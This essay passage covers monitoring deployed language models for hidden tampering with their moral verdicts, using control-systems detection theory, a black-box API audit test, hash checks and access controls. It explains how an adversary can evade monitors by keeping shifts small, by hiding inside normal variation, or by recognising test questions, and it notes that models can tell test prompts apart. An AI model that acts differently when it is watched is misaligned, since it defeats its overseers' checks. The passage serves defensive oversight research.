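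According to a review, *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a lower alarm threshold generally means less damage but more false alarms. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulated 1,000 randomly generated systems and lowered each threshold from the level at which false alarms are impossible. The bound on damage fell linearly, and in many cases lowering the threshold by 25% caused few false alarms. Monitoring a model's verdicts has no such starting level, because an unchanged model can always produce an unusual run of answers, so no finite threshold rules out false alarms.

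*False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) addresses this trade-off with a detector designed to minimise the damage from undetected attacks while keeping the false-alarm rate under a cap. Tuning a CUSUM to a shift of 0.1 points follows the same principle.

### Varying the limits

Another defence is to change the alarm limit so that the adversary cannot know its current value. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, describe an operator who periodically draws the limit at random from a fixed list. The attacker knows the list and the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A small attack avoids an alarm under every limit, while a larger one does more damage but triggers an alarm if the limit is low. The operator chooses the probabilities to minimise the combined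 harm from false alarms and undetected attacks, given a belief about what the attacker wants.

In that model, an attacker who is detected gains nothing, so uncertainty is a strong deterrent. An employee who would lose their job if caught may reason the same way. Random limits help less against an adversary who does not mind being discovered eventually and only wants to alter as many verdicts as possible before then. Random limits cannot reduce the 230 altered verdicts in the example, because the fixed CUSUM is already the best possible detector for that shift and that γ.

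Changing the limits also takes effort. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) counts three losses for the defender: the resources spent changing thresholds, the investigation of false alarms, and the expected damage from undetected attacks. Changing a CUSUM's limit takes almost no effort in itself, but the operator must still check that the whole schedule of limits gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

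### Reviewing a whole year at once

An operator can supplement the CUSUM by comparing each year's verdicts with the frozen baseline. With 365,000 verdicts, the year's average has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. If the baseline is known exactly, a test at the 5% level detects a lasting shift of 0.1 points about half the time. Over three years, the chance rises to about 94%.

The review can also detect changes that come and go, because it measures the average shift over the year, provided that the monitored verdicts are spread evenly over that time. A detector that restarts from zero can miss these changes if each episode is short. The review has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.14 points, whatever its timing. At ten million user verdicts a day, that is a net change of about five million verdicts in a year. The result comes only at the end of the year, so the review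 limits how long tampering can continue but does little to stop it early.

A shift this small is hard to distinguish from error in the baseline. A baseline of 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of 0.3 points, three times the shift the adversary would choose. Reducing the error to a third of that shift would take about 800,000 baseline verdicts. The 0.77√γ limit assumes the baseline has no error.

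It also assumes that an unchanged model's verdicts vary only by chance, but Kaplan's scores also varied between servers. If the operator allows for this by treating a one-point rise as normal, an adversary can maintain a shift of that size indefinitely. At ten million verdicts a day, this would change 100,000 verdicts daily, or 2.3 million in 23 days. Reducing ordinary variation, for instance by always using the same type of server, can therefore limit an adversary more than a better detector would.

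### Changes outside the monitored questions

All of these limits assume that the monitored verdicts shift as much as users' verdicts do. If tampering leaves the monitored verdicts unchanged, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero, so the monitor cannot detect the tampering however long it runs, and any alarm it raises is due to chance.

Suppose that 1% of users' questions concern a subject missing from the reference set, and that the model's approval rate on this subject rises from 10% to 60%. If the model gives ten million verdicts a day, 50,000 of them change daily. The total reaches the earlier example's 2.3 million after 46 days and keeps growing.

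Adding the missing subject helps far more than collecting more verdicts on the subjects already covered. Suppose one question in a set of 200 covers the missing subject, and the operator asks it five times a day. On a pooled chart, the 50-point rise moves the average by only 0.25 points and takes about 78 days to detect. A separate chart for that question would detect it in about four days, even with limits strict enough that 200 such charts together give one false alarm every 1,000 days.

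No reference set can include every subject, so the operator could also score a random sample of users' real conversations. This would catch changes on subjects nobody thought to include, but it exposes private conversations to review and makes the results depend on what users happen to ask. Sampling is also likely to miss changes that are rarely triggered. If a change affects one conversation in a million, an operator who samples 1,000 conversations a day will see an affected one about every three years.

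The same problem arises when a change disappears under test conditions. For example, the drift in Kaplan's experiments was nearly invisible when the model reasoned before answering. The problem is more serious when a model or provider recognises the monitor's questions and treats them differently. In experiments, language models have often been able to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, and a provider can search its logs for a monitor's queries.

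Partial recognition weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount. If the shift is absent from a fraction r of the monitored questions, the monitor sees only 1 − r of it, and the limit on harm to users becomes

0.77σ√(NT/f) / (1 − r)

In the main example, the limit is 2.3 million altered verdicts if the adversary recognises none of the monitor's questions, 4.6 million if it recognises half, and 23 million if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. Making the questions hard to recognise is therefore as important as asking more of them. The operator would need 100 times as many monitored verdicts to make up for 90% recognition by sampling alone.

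### Probes that resemble ordinary traffic

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the provider ordinary user prompts and uses each one only once. This avoids the repetition that reveals a fixed reference set to the provider. The method is for open-weight models, because the auditor runs a local copy to get a baseline for each prompt.

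The test works as follows:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations and gets one reply to each from the provider.
2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. A program scores every reply by how predictable the local copy finds it. For each token, the program finds its position in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, and then averages the logarithms of these positions.
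4. For each prompt, the program ranks the provider's reply among the 100 local replies, with ties broken at random.
5. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so across the 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The auditor uses a standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, to check whether they are.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider that sends some of its queries to a different model. They measured how often the test detected the substitution at each share of diverted queries, from none to all, and averaged these rates into a single score. A score of 1 would mean near-certain detection of even the smallest diversion.

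| Hidden change | Score |
|---|---|
| System prompt that disables safety behaviour | 0.86–0.90 |
| Weights reduced to 4-bit precision | 0.39–0.64 |
| Weights reduced to 8-bit precision | 0.05–0.13 |

A score of 0.89 would mean a threshold of 11% of queries diverted if the test never detected a smaller share and always detected a larger one. The test also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. It mostly missed the change to 8-bit precision, as did the two other methods compared.

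The researchers also tried the test on commercial services. For a small Llama model, it found a difference from the local copy in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another. When they ran the same three models on a different graphics processor, it found a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%. The results for the commercial services do not show what had changed or why.

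Like other change tests, this one does not measure values, and ordinary prompts contain few moral questions. An auditor could adapt it by asking the provider a new moral question once and comparing its verdict with 100 verdicts from the local copy, but Zhu and colleagues did not try this. They also did not test the method against a provider that knows how it works and diverts only the replies most likely to look unusual. The method cannot be used on closed models, because the auditor has no authentic copy to run.

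### Access controls and weight checks

No set of questions can rule out a hidden change, so an operator also needs to protect the model directly. One way is to compute a cryptographic hash of the approved weights and system prompt and regularly compare it with the hash of the files in use. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, so this check detects a 0.1-point shift as readily as a 30-point one, without needing 233,000 verdicts, even if the tampering affects only one rare subject.

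A hash check needs access to the servers, which an outside auditor usually lacks. It also proves only that the files are unchanged. A provider could store the approved files but use different ones to answer users, so the check also has to cover the program that loads the model and the router that directs requests. It doesn't cover documents that the model retrieves while answering.

Access controls reduce the chance of tampering. The operator can require a second person to approve every change to the weights, system prompt or routing rules, and keep a log that the person making the change cannot edit. The software should refuse to deploy unapproved changes, because the Grok edit of May 2025 showed that a written rule is not enough.

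These controls cannot show whether an approved change is harmful. A manager might approve a new system prompt without realising that it makes the model more tolerant of lying, or someone might have corrupted the training data before anyone computed a hash. In either case, every file would match its approved version, and the problem could show up only in the model's verdicts. For industrial plants, Umsonst and colleagues similarly recommend supplementing encryption and authentication with detectors based on the plant's behaviour.
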